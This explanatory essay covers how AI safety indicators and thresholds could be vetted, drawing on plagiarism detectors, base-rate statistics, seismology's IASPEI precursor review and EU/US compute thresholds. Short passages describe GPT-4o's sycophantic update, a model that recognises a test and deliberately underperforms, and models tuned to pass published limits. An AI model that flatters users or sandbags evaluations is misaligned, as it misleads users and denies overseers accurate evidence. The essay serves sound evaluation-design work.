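# How AI safety indicators are vetted before they trigger release or regulatory decisions

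## What an indicator must show before anyone acts on it

An AI safety indicator is a measurement that people treat as a sign that an AI system, or AI development as a whole, is becoming dangerous. It can be a model's score on a test of hacking skill, the amount of computation used to train the model, or the pace of AI research. Developers take such measurements before they release a model, government institutes take their own, and some laws attach duties to them. An indicator's threshold is the value at which a stated consequence should follow, and an indicator with a threshold and a consequence is a trigger. For example, when a score passes the threshold, a developer might delay a release or have to report to a regulator.

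Vetting means nominating, testing, reviewing and publishing an indicator before anyone uses it as a trigger. Indicators need vetting because a trigger can hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

### An everyday trigger

Universities already face a smaller version of this problem. Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, also sells a detector whose indicator is a score for how much of a student's essay looks machine-written. Since July 2024, the company has shown an asterisk in place of any score between zero and 20% because false positives are more common in that range, so 20% works as a threshold. If a university chooses to attach a consequence to the score, it is a misconduct case. According to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that the Canadian university stop using such detectors, Turnitin itself warns against punishing a student on the score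 alone.

Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* puts the detector's false-positive rate below 1%. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that Vanderbilt University had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. If all of those papers were honest, a 1% rate would wrongly flag 750 of them. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in 2023.

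### Compute, capability and risk

The thresholds in use for advanced AI differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds and assigns each a separate role.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

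A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Some tests for it measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. Most developers' thresholds are capability thresholds, and they appear in the developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards each threshold requires.

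A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Older industries have them. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

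A risk threshold is the most principled of these, since harm is what everyone is worried about. But nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to compare it with a limit. There are few past incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Capabilities are far easier to test, so they serve as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a risk threshold first, tracing the steps from a capability to a harm, and placing the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. Decisions then rest mainly on the capability test.

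This arrangement leaves out the parts of risk that lie outside the model. A capability score doesn't reflect how many people want to do harm, what access they have to the model, or the state of society's defences. With direct risk thresholds, the estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is one recent attempt to set risk thresholds. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and bases its thresholds on historical data. Of 387 recorded chemical plots, 214 ended in the use of an agent and 11 in mass casualties, so the thresholds for chemical weapons are a 55% likelihood of use and a 3% likelihood of mass casualties. Eleven cases are little evidence for setting a threshold, and many other dangers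 are less well documented than chemical plots.

### What vetting would ask

Whichever kind of threshold it serves, an indicator needs some showing that it works. Seismologists once set up a formal procedure for nominating earthquake warning signs, and some AI developers publish criteria for their own thresholds. A full vetting procedure would ask the proposer of an indicator for:

1. a definition exact enough that a second team, measuring the same model, would get the same value;
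2. a stated hypothesis that links the value to a particular harm;
3. a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the indicator wrongly flags;
4. a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that it fails to flag;
5. a prospective test, in which the proposer fixes the prediction and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome;
6. review by people with no stake in the result;
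7. publication of all of this, including the failures.

Many AI safety tests fail the first two items. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review, found that only 79 of the benchmarks it surveyed (38%) explicitly tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule.) *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, adds a requirement that belongs with the definition: benchmark authors should state in advance how they intend a score to be interpreted and what decision it is for.

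An indicator's miss rate and false-alarm rate have to be reported together, because either one alone is easy to drive to zero. A rule that calls everything dangerous, for example, never misses a dangerous case. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four benchmarks for AI agents, found that on one of them, R-Judge, a rule that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the tested models. The audit's remedy is to publish the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes instead of one summary score.

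An error rate also depends on the population on which it was measured. Mount Royal University cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors of machine-written text wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of essays by non-native writers of English and almost none by native speakers. Editing can also make detectors miss more machine-written text. In a 2024 experiment, Turnitin's accuracy on such text fell from 50% to 7.9% after light editing of the kind a student might try. An error rate of "under 1%" is therefore incomplete without the population it applies to. For an AI model, the comparable question is whether the indicator still works on systems unlike those its designers tested, including systems that someone has adjusted to pass.

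Medicine adopted the last three items on the list after drugs had harmed patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that early drug approvals took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led to trials of adequate size with plans registered beforehand. Kaur asks for the same in AI safety testing. Before deciding on deployment, developers would register the kinds of harm, the rates they hope to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria, and independent reviewers would judge whether the design can support the claim. Current practice falls short of this. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one measured harm rate for which the developer gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

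### Construct validity

Even a repeatable test with a clear definition can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute, or "construct", that its users say it measures, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence for it. The test should cover the whole attribute, not only the part that is easy to score. Its results should predict something outside the test, ideally behaviour in real use. They should also agree with other tests of the same attribute and differ from tests of something else.

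Safety benchmarks labelled as measuring the same thing often rank AI models quite differently, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which draws on the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. When two benchmarks disagree in this way, at least one is not measuring what its label says, and a regulator cannot tell which from the scores. Benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. Caban reports an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the list of capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

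HELM Safety, a widely used safety score, is an average over five benchmarks, and readers commonly take it as a measurement of a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that this reading assumes a single attribute behind the model's answers, and someone would first have to show that such an attribute exists.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the automated tests had looked good and the small group of trial users had liked the model. None of the tests that governed release measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. User approval was a poor measure of good behaviour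 here because flattery is one of the things people approve of. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

A sound test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A threshold on a saturated test flags nearly every new model, whether or not it is dangerous.

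### How many alarms are real

Suppose an indicator has passed all of this and is known to catch exactly 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag exactly 10% of harmless ones. Suppose too that the base rate, the share of tested models that are dangerous, is one in 20. For 1,000 models, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
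| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of 140 alarms, 45 are real, or about 32%. Most people expect a much higher figure from an indicator that is right nine times in ten on both dangerous and harmless models. But harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so among 1,000 models the indicator correctly flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones.

The 68% is the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that turn out to be false. It is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, which is 10% in this example. Weather forecasters distinguish the two, as in EUMeTrain's training page *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, though they don't always use the same names. The distinction matters because only the ratio depends on the base rate. The same indicator's alarms would be right 90% of the time if half of all models were dangerous,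 but less than 1% of the time if one in 1,000 were.

Mount Royal University cites a calculation for an essay detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest papers and catches 90% of machine-written ones. The chance that a flagged paper is machine-written depends on how many students use AI. If 1% of papers are machine-written, the chance is about 48%, and if 20% are, it is about 96%. No university knows this share for its own papers, and the share of AI models that are dangerous is similarly unknown.

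When dangerous models are rare, reducing false alarms makes a flag more credible than catching the last few dangerous models would. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% increases it to 49%.

Adding tests to a release gate helps less when the tests share blind spots, as they tend to. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) analyzes a gate that clears a model only if it passes every test. Each test misses 30% of flawed models and fails 5% of good ones, and flawed models outnumber good ones by 100 to 1. If the tests err independently, eight are enough to make 99% of the cleared models good. If the tests' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3, the gate needs 74 tests to reach that level. At 0.5, it needs 5,182 and rejects more than 90% of good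 models.

### Why the error rates are hard to state

The two rates assumed in the calculation above are mostly unknown for AI, and the number of existing models limits how well anyone could estimate them.

If a developer tests an indicator on 20 harmless models and it flags none, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true rate of *f*, the chance of no flags on 20 independent models is (1 − *f*)^20, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that rate, only a quarter of the alarms in the earlier example would be real. To bring the upper bound under 1%, the developer would need to test 299 harmless models without a false alarm.

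The bound on an indicator's miss rate is usually worse, because there are fewer dangerous models to test it on. An indicator that catches all five of the dangerous models it is tested on could still have a miss rate of 45%.

An indicator's error rates measure how well it sorts models, so each model counts as one case, even if it answers thousands of test questions. Those answers show how that one model behaves. For example, Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

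A model often counts as less than one independent observation. Pollanen warns that checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single training run, do not automatically count as independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. Two related models from Meta did so in 97% of such cases. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about seven independent models. If all the models in each family pass or fail together, the twenty count as four, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 14% to 53%.

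Measuring an indicator's error rates requires cases labelled as dangerous or safe, and for catastrophic harm those labels are missing. A developer that withholds a flagged model never learns whether the flag was right. In one of Pollanen's configurations, certifying a release gate from data alone would take about 221,000 models already known to be unacceptable.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are also biased toward misses, because they record the most dangerous thing that testers managed to get a model to do, which is a lower bound on what it can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how having few tests near the true level of danger makes the estimate too low and delays testers in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would lower the estimate further.

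A partial solution is the positive control Kaur recommends, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, on which testers can measure how often their procedure finds it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Testers can also measure error rates where people can check the individual cases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether models give harmful answers to prompts designed to get around their safeguards, reports that its automated grader passes 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates are high, but a user can correct for them. Human annotators can read and label the single answers this benchmark grades, but nobody can check in the same way whether a whole model is dangerous.

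### When a mostly false alarm is worth heeding

An indicator with 68% false alarms can still be useful, because whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false one compared with ignoring a real one.

Let *C* be the cost of acting, for instance by delaying a release, and *L* the loss if the danger is real and no one acts. If the probability of danger is *p*, doing nothing leads to an average loss of *pL*, while acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Acting is therefore better on average whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. At the 32% probability in the example, *L* must be more than about 3.1 times *C* to justify acting. If *L* is 100 times *C*, a 2% probability is enough. This rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If a delay prevents only half of it, *L* must be more than about 6.2 times *C* at the same 32% probability.

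*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. Since $60 is 10% of $600, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false without any error on his part, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

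The best objection to the rule is that people may stop responding after false alarms, and an alarm that people ignore prevents nothing. Roulston and Smith account for this by letting the response rate fall as false alarms become more frequent. In their simplest version, when acting costs very little relative to the loss, the best probability at which to warn is about 58%. This is far above *C*/*L* and close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. How much of this applies to AI depends on the trigger. A legal duty still applies after a false alarm unless legislators repeal it, but a voluntary commitment is much easier to abandon.

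Anyone whose main concern is catastrophe should accept more false alarms than would minimize the average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as the protection against it. A warning system with a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% keeps the worst monthly losses lowest. The gap between the two rates widens as the hazard becomes rarer.

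Neither refinement settles what *C* and *L* are for an AI model. The developer bears most of *C*, the cost of a delay, while *L*, the loss from a dangerous release, falls largely on others, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. A yes-or-no warning already contains someone's unstated assumption about *C*/*L*, as Roulston and Smith point out about weather forecasts. Kaur proposes that evaluators state the assumption and use it to set the size of the test. A regulator might start from even odds and consider an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. If the feared harm rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the feared rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the regulator would need 92,097.

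## Earthquake precursors: a formal procedure for nominating warning signs

By the late 1980s seismologists had dozens of candidate warning signs for earthquakes, but no agreed way of sorting them. These signs, called precursors, are changes that appear before an earthquake and might help predict it. Researchers had reported such changes in the gas content of wells, groundwater levels, the tilt of the land, electric currents in the soil and animal behaviour. A government could use a reliable precursor as a trigger, evacuating a city whenever it appeared.

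At the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior (IASPEI), the Sub-Commission on Earthquake Prediction set up a peer-review procedure and invited researchers to nominate precursors for a Preliminary List of Significant Precursors. *The IASPEI procedure for the evaluation of earthquake precursors* (Wyss and Booth, 1997) gives the list's two main aims as agreeing on the criteria that a validated precursor must satisfy and finding cases that satisfy them.

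### From nomination to decision

Precursors were difficult or impossible to test independently, so reviewers judged only case histories, not predictions of future earthquakes. Each case history recorded a signal and the earthquake that followed it.

Researchers nominated their own results. The first round appeared in *Evaluation of Proposed Earthquake Precursors* (1991), a 94-page volume edited by the seismologist Max Wyss. One case concerns land tilt before the 1944 Tonankai earthquake in Japan. In another, the nominators used old survey measurements to calculate strain before the 1923 Kanto earthquake. Several cases fill no more than two or three pages.

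Reviewers commented on each nomination by mail, and a panel gave an opinion. The nomination was then accepted for the list, rejected or left undecided. Wyss (1997) reports in *Second round of evaluations of proposed earthquake precursors* that for 37 of the 40 nominations, IASPEI had published the nomination, the mail reviews, the panel's opinion and any reply from the authors. Anyone who wanted to revive a rejected precursor could look up what the reviewers had found wrong with it.

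The validation criteria came under five headings. The first was the physical model, a hypothesis about why the signal should come before an earthquake. Radon, for example, is a radioactive gas that escapes from rocks containing uranium. The hypothesis is that rising stress cracks the rock and releases more of the gas. Laboratory experiments in the early 1980s found that fracturing rock gives off more radon.

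The second heading was data quality. Some researchers thought magnetic disturbances before California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake were a precursor, but EARTH Magazine's *Earthquake prediction* reports that a later analysis traced them to a faulty sensor.

Nominators also had to define an anomaly, the change that counts as abnormal, and give rules for how near, how soon and how large an earthquake must be to match it. If the rules are loose enough, almost any signal can be matched to an earthquake. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a review that ten geoscientists wrote for the Italian government, reports that researchers had linked gas and radon signals to earthquakes up to about 1,000 km away, from hours to months later, at magnitudes from below 1.5 to 7.9.

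The last heading was statistical significance, which means evidence that the matches are more than luck.

This procedure did well on the previous section's requirements for definitions, hypotheses, outside review and the publication of failures. It could not test warning signs prospectively, because its panels looked only at earthquakes that had already happened. Case histories are also a poor source of error rates, because we can't learn how often groundwater rises without an earthquake from a record of one earthquake that followed such a rise.

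A rejection was not final, and the second round included one nomination that IASPEI had considered before. Wyss and Booth write that a precursor missing from the list might still be useful, but that its proponents had more work to do before it would convince anyone. The sub-commission also did not guarantee that a listed precursor could be used to predict earthquakes.

### Five entries out of forty

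Of the 40 nominations, the sub-commission rejected 31, accepted five for its list and left four undecided for lack of data and adequate testing. It evaluated ten of the 40 in the second round, rejecting six, accepting two and leaving two undecided.

The five entries were:

- foreshocks;
- preshocks;
- seismic quiescence before major aftershocks;
- a decrease of radon in groundwater;
- a rise in the groundwater level.

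The first three are patterns in the earthquake record. The two groundwater entries each rested on a single instance, and the sub-commission accepted them only tentatively, for further investigation. Three of the four undecided cases concerned deformation of the Earth's crust, and the fourth concerned seismic quiescence.

According to Wyss and Booth, none of the five had met the criteria well enough for a permanent place on the list. The sub-commission's chair wrote in 1997 that they only had "a better than average chance of becoming useful in earthquake prediction some day". Wyss also said that seismologists could not predict earthquakes, because nobody knew how to use the listed precursors to do so. In the terms used for AI, the list had indicators but no thresholds.

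Review this strict could also reject a good precursor. Christopher Scholz, a seismologist writing on a US Geological Survey page, makes this complaint about the treatment of a 1970s theory that rock about to fail swells with tiny cracks, which should change the speed of seismic waves passing through it. Californian researchers looked for this change, one of the precursors the theory predicted, around a few moderate earthquakes and did not find it. Scholz considers those tests half-hearted and inconclusive, and objects that the field accepted them by consensus as grounds for abandoning both the theory and the precursor. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting gives a stronger reason for dropping the precursor. The first reports described changes of about 10%, but repeated measurements found changes of less than 1 or 2%, which other researchers could rarely reproduce. Still,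 Scholz's complaint is a good argument for having an "undecided" group, which kept weakly tested precursors from being counted as refuted.

### Case 23: seismic quiescence

Seismic quiescence is a drop in the number of small earthquakes in an area, which some seismologists believe comes before a large one. Wyss, Habermann and colleagues (1997) argued for this link in a 35-page paper, *Case 23 nomination of precursory seismic quiescence as a significant precursor*.

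The main difficulty was that a quiet period, or quiescence, can be an artefact. When a monitoring network changes its instruments or the way it calculates magnitudes, fewer small earthquakes may enter the catalogue even though the ground is as active as before. The nominators replied that they had studied several very strong quiescences in detail, that the drops were highly significant, and that changes in the catalogues could not reasonably explain them. Researchers had also begun to measure quiescence instead of judging it by eye. The nominators concluded that quiescence was real and the method mature enough for the list, but that its role in producing earthquakes needed considerably more study.

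The list includes quiescence only as a precursor to major aftershocks. Case 23 proposed a broader claim, and it is very probably the quiescence case among the four left undecided.

Wyss was the first-named nominator of Case 23, edited the first-round volume and wrote the second-round summary. A procedure that requires reviewers with no stake in the result would have separated those roles. But the overlap, which anyone can see in the files IASPEI published, does not seem to have helped the nomination.

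The panel had good reason to be cautious. In 1990, Wyss and two co-authors published a *Nature* article whose title called quiescence at Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, an indication of an imminent earthquake. The US Geological Survey also expected one, because the fault had ruptured there about every 22 years, and it gave 95% confidence that the next would come before January 1993. The earthquake came in September 2004. One late earthquake does not refute quiescence as a precursor, but the 1990 prediction tested the idea in a way no case history could, because it could fail.

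### The VAN predictions and the test against chance

The longest argument over statistical significance concerned a Greek method that issued predictions in advance. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began reporting low-frequency electric signals in the ground before earthquakes. By 1984 their group, known as VAN after their initials, claimed that the signals and earthquakes corresponded one to one. The group sent out its predictions by telegram.

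Greece has so many earthquakes that some predictions will come true by luck. Suppose earthquakes arrive independently at an average rate *r*, and an alarm lasts for a time *T*. If we divide *T* into *n* short intervals, each has a chance of about *rT*/*n* of containing an earthquake. The chance that none of them contains one is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. The alarm therefore succeeds by luck with probability 1 − exp(−*rT*).

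*Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* (Mulargia and Gasperini, 1992) reports 31 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more in its study area in Greece over the 1,065 days between January 1987 and November 1989, so *r* is about 0.029 a day. For an 11-day alarm, *rT* is 0.32 and the chance of a lucky success is 27%. The chance rises to 47% for a 22-day alarm, and a 100-day alarm would almost always succeed by luck.

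An alarm that also specifies a location is less likely to be right by luck. A circle with a radius of 120 km covers about a sixth of the study area. If earthquakes were spread evenly over the area, limiting the 11-day alarm to that circle would reduce its chance of being right by luck from 27% to about 5%.

Mulargia and Gasperini tested 29 of the 32 predictions that VAN had issued in those three years. VAN's own criteria for a successful prediction allowed an error of either 30 or 120 km, a delay of either 11 or 22 days, and several minimum magnitudes, so they tried every combination. Under the loosest rules, 28 of the 29 predictions were correct, but by the same rules VAN should have predicted 547 earthquakes. Under the strictest distance and time limits, at most one prediction was correct. No combination came near the usual 5% level of significance, and luck alone would match or beat the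 best result 17% of the time. They also found that after earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, VAN tended to issue predictions for the same place and magnitude.

The VAN group replied that a correct prediction has to be right about time, place and magnitude at once, so the chance of succeeding by luck is the product of three probabilities. It said Mulargia and Gasperini had left out two of them, and that including place alone would cut the chance by more than a factor of ten. The group also objected that its critics had applied different magnitude limits to predictions and earthquakes, which inflated the number of earthquakes VAN should have predicted and meant that even a perfect predictor could fail.

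The objection about place is sound. Mulargia and Gasperini counted nine successes using an 11-day limit, a 120 km radius and earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.0. At the rate *r*, 29 alarms of 11 days would coincide with about 9.3 earthquakes by chance, and the probability of nine or more is 58%, the figure they report. But this calculation includes earthquakes anywhere in the study area, while the nine successes also had to be in the right place. If earthquakes were spread evenly across the area, chance would account for only about 1.5 successes.

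The critics' better argument is that earthquakes cluster in space and time, most obviously as aftershocks. Without measuring anything in the ground, someone who waits for an earthquake and then predicts another nearby will beat a benchmark that assumes earthquakes occur independently. One scheme that relied only on clustering predicted about 5% of earthquakes, a result expected less than once in a thousand tries under that benchmark. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested VAN under the group's updated rules and found it formally successful on the Greek catalogue, but attributed the success to clustering or to the group's having adjusted its rules afterwards. VAN tended to issue predictions after large earthquakes, which fits the first explanation. In an earlier comparison, Mulargia and Gasperini issued 24 imaginary predictions at random times, all of magnitude 5.0 and for one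 point at the centre of Greece's recorded earthquakes. These did better than VAN's own, and because they named a place, the group's main objection has less force against them.

Other assessments also disagreed. Critics who checked 22 of the group's claimed successes judged 74% to be false, because no earthquake matched the prediction as specified, and attributed another 9% to chance. Hamada (1993) counted six of 12 earthquakes as predicted and rejected chance as the explanation with 99.8% confidence. As Park (1996) fairly noted, some but not all statistical analyses showed the method doing better than random sampling.

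This disagreement lasted because nobody had set the rules beforehand. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, pointed out that even the telegrams did not fully specify the predicted earthquakes, so every evaluator had to make decisions after the event. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, proposed a two-step remedy. Researchers may first search old data for a precursor under any rules they like, but they must then test it on independent data without changing those rules. Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997), in *Earthquakes cannot be predicted*, blamed the field's unending controversy on proponents' failure to state their claims as testable hypotheses. The VAN group still defends its method, and in 2018 it published new tests that it interprets as showing information far beyond chance.

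The evaluator can avoid assuming a rate *r* by keeping the real earthquakes as they are and comparing the real alarms with an equal number at the same places and of the same lengths but at random times. Mulargia used this comparison on two sets of geochemical precursors, and neither did significantly better than the random alarms.

### The 2011 verdict

Small earthquakes began shaking the town of L'Aquila, in central Italy, in January 2009. Giuliani, a laboratory technician, issued predictions through the media based on radon measurements, an unvetted precursor. At least two of the predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms, but they caused widespread concern and obliged officials to respond. On 31 March, a national advisory commission concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure precursor of a strong one. On 6 April, a strong earthquake killed more than 300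 people. The government then appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of that earthquake.

A review body can reject a prediction before the predicted date and still not stop it from spreading. In the United States, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council examined a forecast by the self-styled climatologist Iben Browning that disaster would strike New Madrid, Missouri, on 3 December 1990. According to LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*, the council announced in October that the forecast had no scientific basis, but the media publicized it anyway. The council had become inactive by the mid-1990s, according to EARTH Magazine.

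The Italian government's commission was looking for a diagnostic precursor, a signal that gives the place, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake with high probability and few errors. It concluded that the search had failed and was not optimistic that it would succeed soon. It found that later testing had not confirmed the VAN group's optimistic claims. It also criticized seismologists for seldom collecting enough data between earthquakes to count false alarms and misses. Where the data did exist, the error rates were high.

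Case histories of radon can hide false alarms. IASPEI had put a groundwater radon signal on its list, and one compilation contains 125 reported radon changes associated with 86 earthquakes. But only about 10% of all recorded anomalies came before an earthquake, which implies a false-alarm ratio of about 90%. Records spanning decades in Iceland and along the San Andreas fault did not support radon as a diagnostic precursor.

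Foreshocks have proved more useful, though not as an alarm. No one can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the large one has happened. But a small earthquake raises the probability of a larger one nearby, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more, and forecasters in California have used this for decades. On the day before the L'Aquila earthquake, a model based on this pattern would have put the probability of a large earthquake near the town at about 100 times its usual level, but still well below 1%. Under the cost rule in the previous section, a 1% probability justifies an evacuation only if evacuating would prevent a loss more than 100 times its cost. Cheaper precautions, such as checking emergency supplies, are justified at much lower probabilities. For this reason, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting recommended publishing probabilities and choosing alert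 thresholds by weighing costs against benefits.

### Testing centres

The IASPEI procedure lacked a way to compare earthquake forecasts under common rules, which seismologists have since built. A five-year project in California began making such comparisons in 2006, and an international partnership, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), grew out of it.

Researchers who submit a model to CSEP must document it, preferably by providing the source code. Before the experiment starts, the organizers fix the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring method. The researchers may tune the model on old data, but those data do not count towards its score. They cannot alter the model once the experiment is running, and they take no part in the scoring. Anyone who reruns the test should get the same result.

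The score has two parts, reliability and skill. Reliability is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often earthquakes occur. Skill is the improvement over a reference forecast. It is needed because a reliable forecast can be worthless, such as the safe prediction that Italy will have an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere within a year.

Prospective tests have given modest but usable results. Clustering models have improved short-term forecasts in California and after the L'Aquila earthquake. One family of alarm methods, which looks for patterns in earthquake catalogues, has a record of about two decades outside CSEP. It beat a reference forecast by a factor of two to four, though 30% to 70% of its alarms were false. Critics dispute even that gain because the rate of large earthquakes in the reference forecast is uncertain.

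Researchers do not always use the testing centres available to them. Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza (2025) report in *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* that most forecasts made with AI have not gone through the standardized tests, and that seismologists have yet to agree on minimum requirements. The China Earthquake Administration's *Haicheng Initiative*, whose partners include IASPEI, still calls for rigorous testing against registered observables.

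### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these seismologists applies the IASPEI procedure to AI indicators. Mousavi and colleagues discuss AI only as a tool for forecasting earthquakes. A panel could review a nominated AI indicator under much the same five headings and publish its reasons, but the evidence would be much harder to get.

Greece had 31 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.0 in under three years, enough to estimate *r* and calculate how well predictions would do by chance. Large earthquakes are much rarer, and a single fault in the L'Aquila region may go 500 to 2,000 years between them. But in an active region, earthquakes are about ten times as common at each step down in magnitude, so seismologists can use frequent small events to estimate the rate of rare large ones. There is no catalogue of AI catastrophes from which to estimate *r*, and nobody has established a similar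 rule linking minor AI incidents to major ones.

Evacuating a city also does not affect whether an earthquake happens, so everyone learns whether the alarm was right, whereas a developer that withholds a flagged model does not learn whether the flag was right.

Publishing the exact definition of an anomaly is one of the best features of the IASPEI procedure, but it carries a risk for AI indicators that it never had for earthquake precursors. Measuring a fault or publishing a limit does not change how the fault behaves. An AI model, however, can end up below a published limit without being any safer.

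Seismologists can also wait years for test results. In August 2009 CSEP began a five-year test of long-term forecasts for Italy, whose faults would hardly change in that time. An AI indicator tested for five years would have to work on several generations of models that did not exist when the test began.

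## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators wrote a training compute threshold and its consequences into law and left the testing for later. The IASPEI panels worked in the opposite order, reviewing 40 earthquake precursors without attaching a threshold to any of them.

### Where the numbers came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The order gives no reason for this figure, which was a placeholder until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025,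 before the department finished the rule.

The European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and set the training compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

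*Recital 111* of the Act justifies using compute on the grounds that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and that compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the law took effect. That reasoning would equally support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^26. The European Commission says it chose the actual threshold to capture the most advanced models, and adds that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

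Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The European threshold therefore covered models that already existed, but the American one was above even the best model at the time and would apply only to the next generation.

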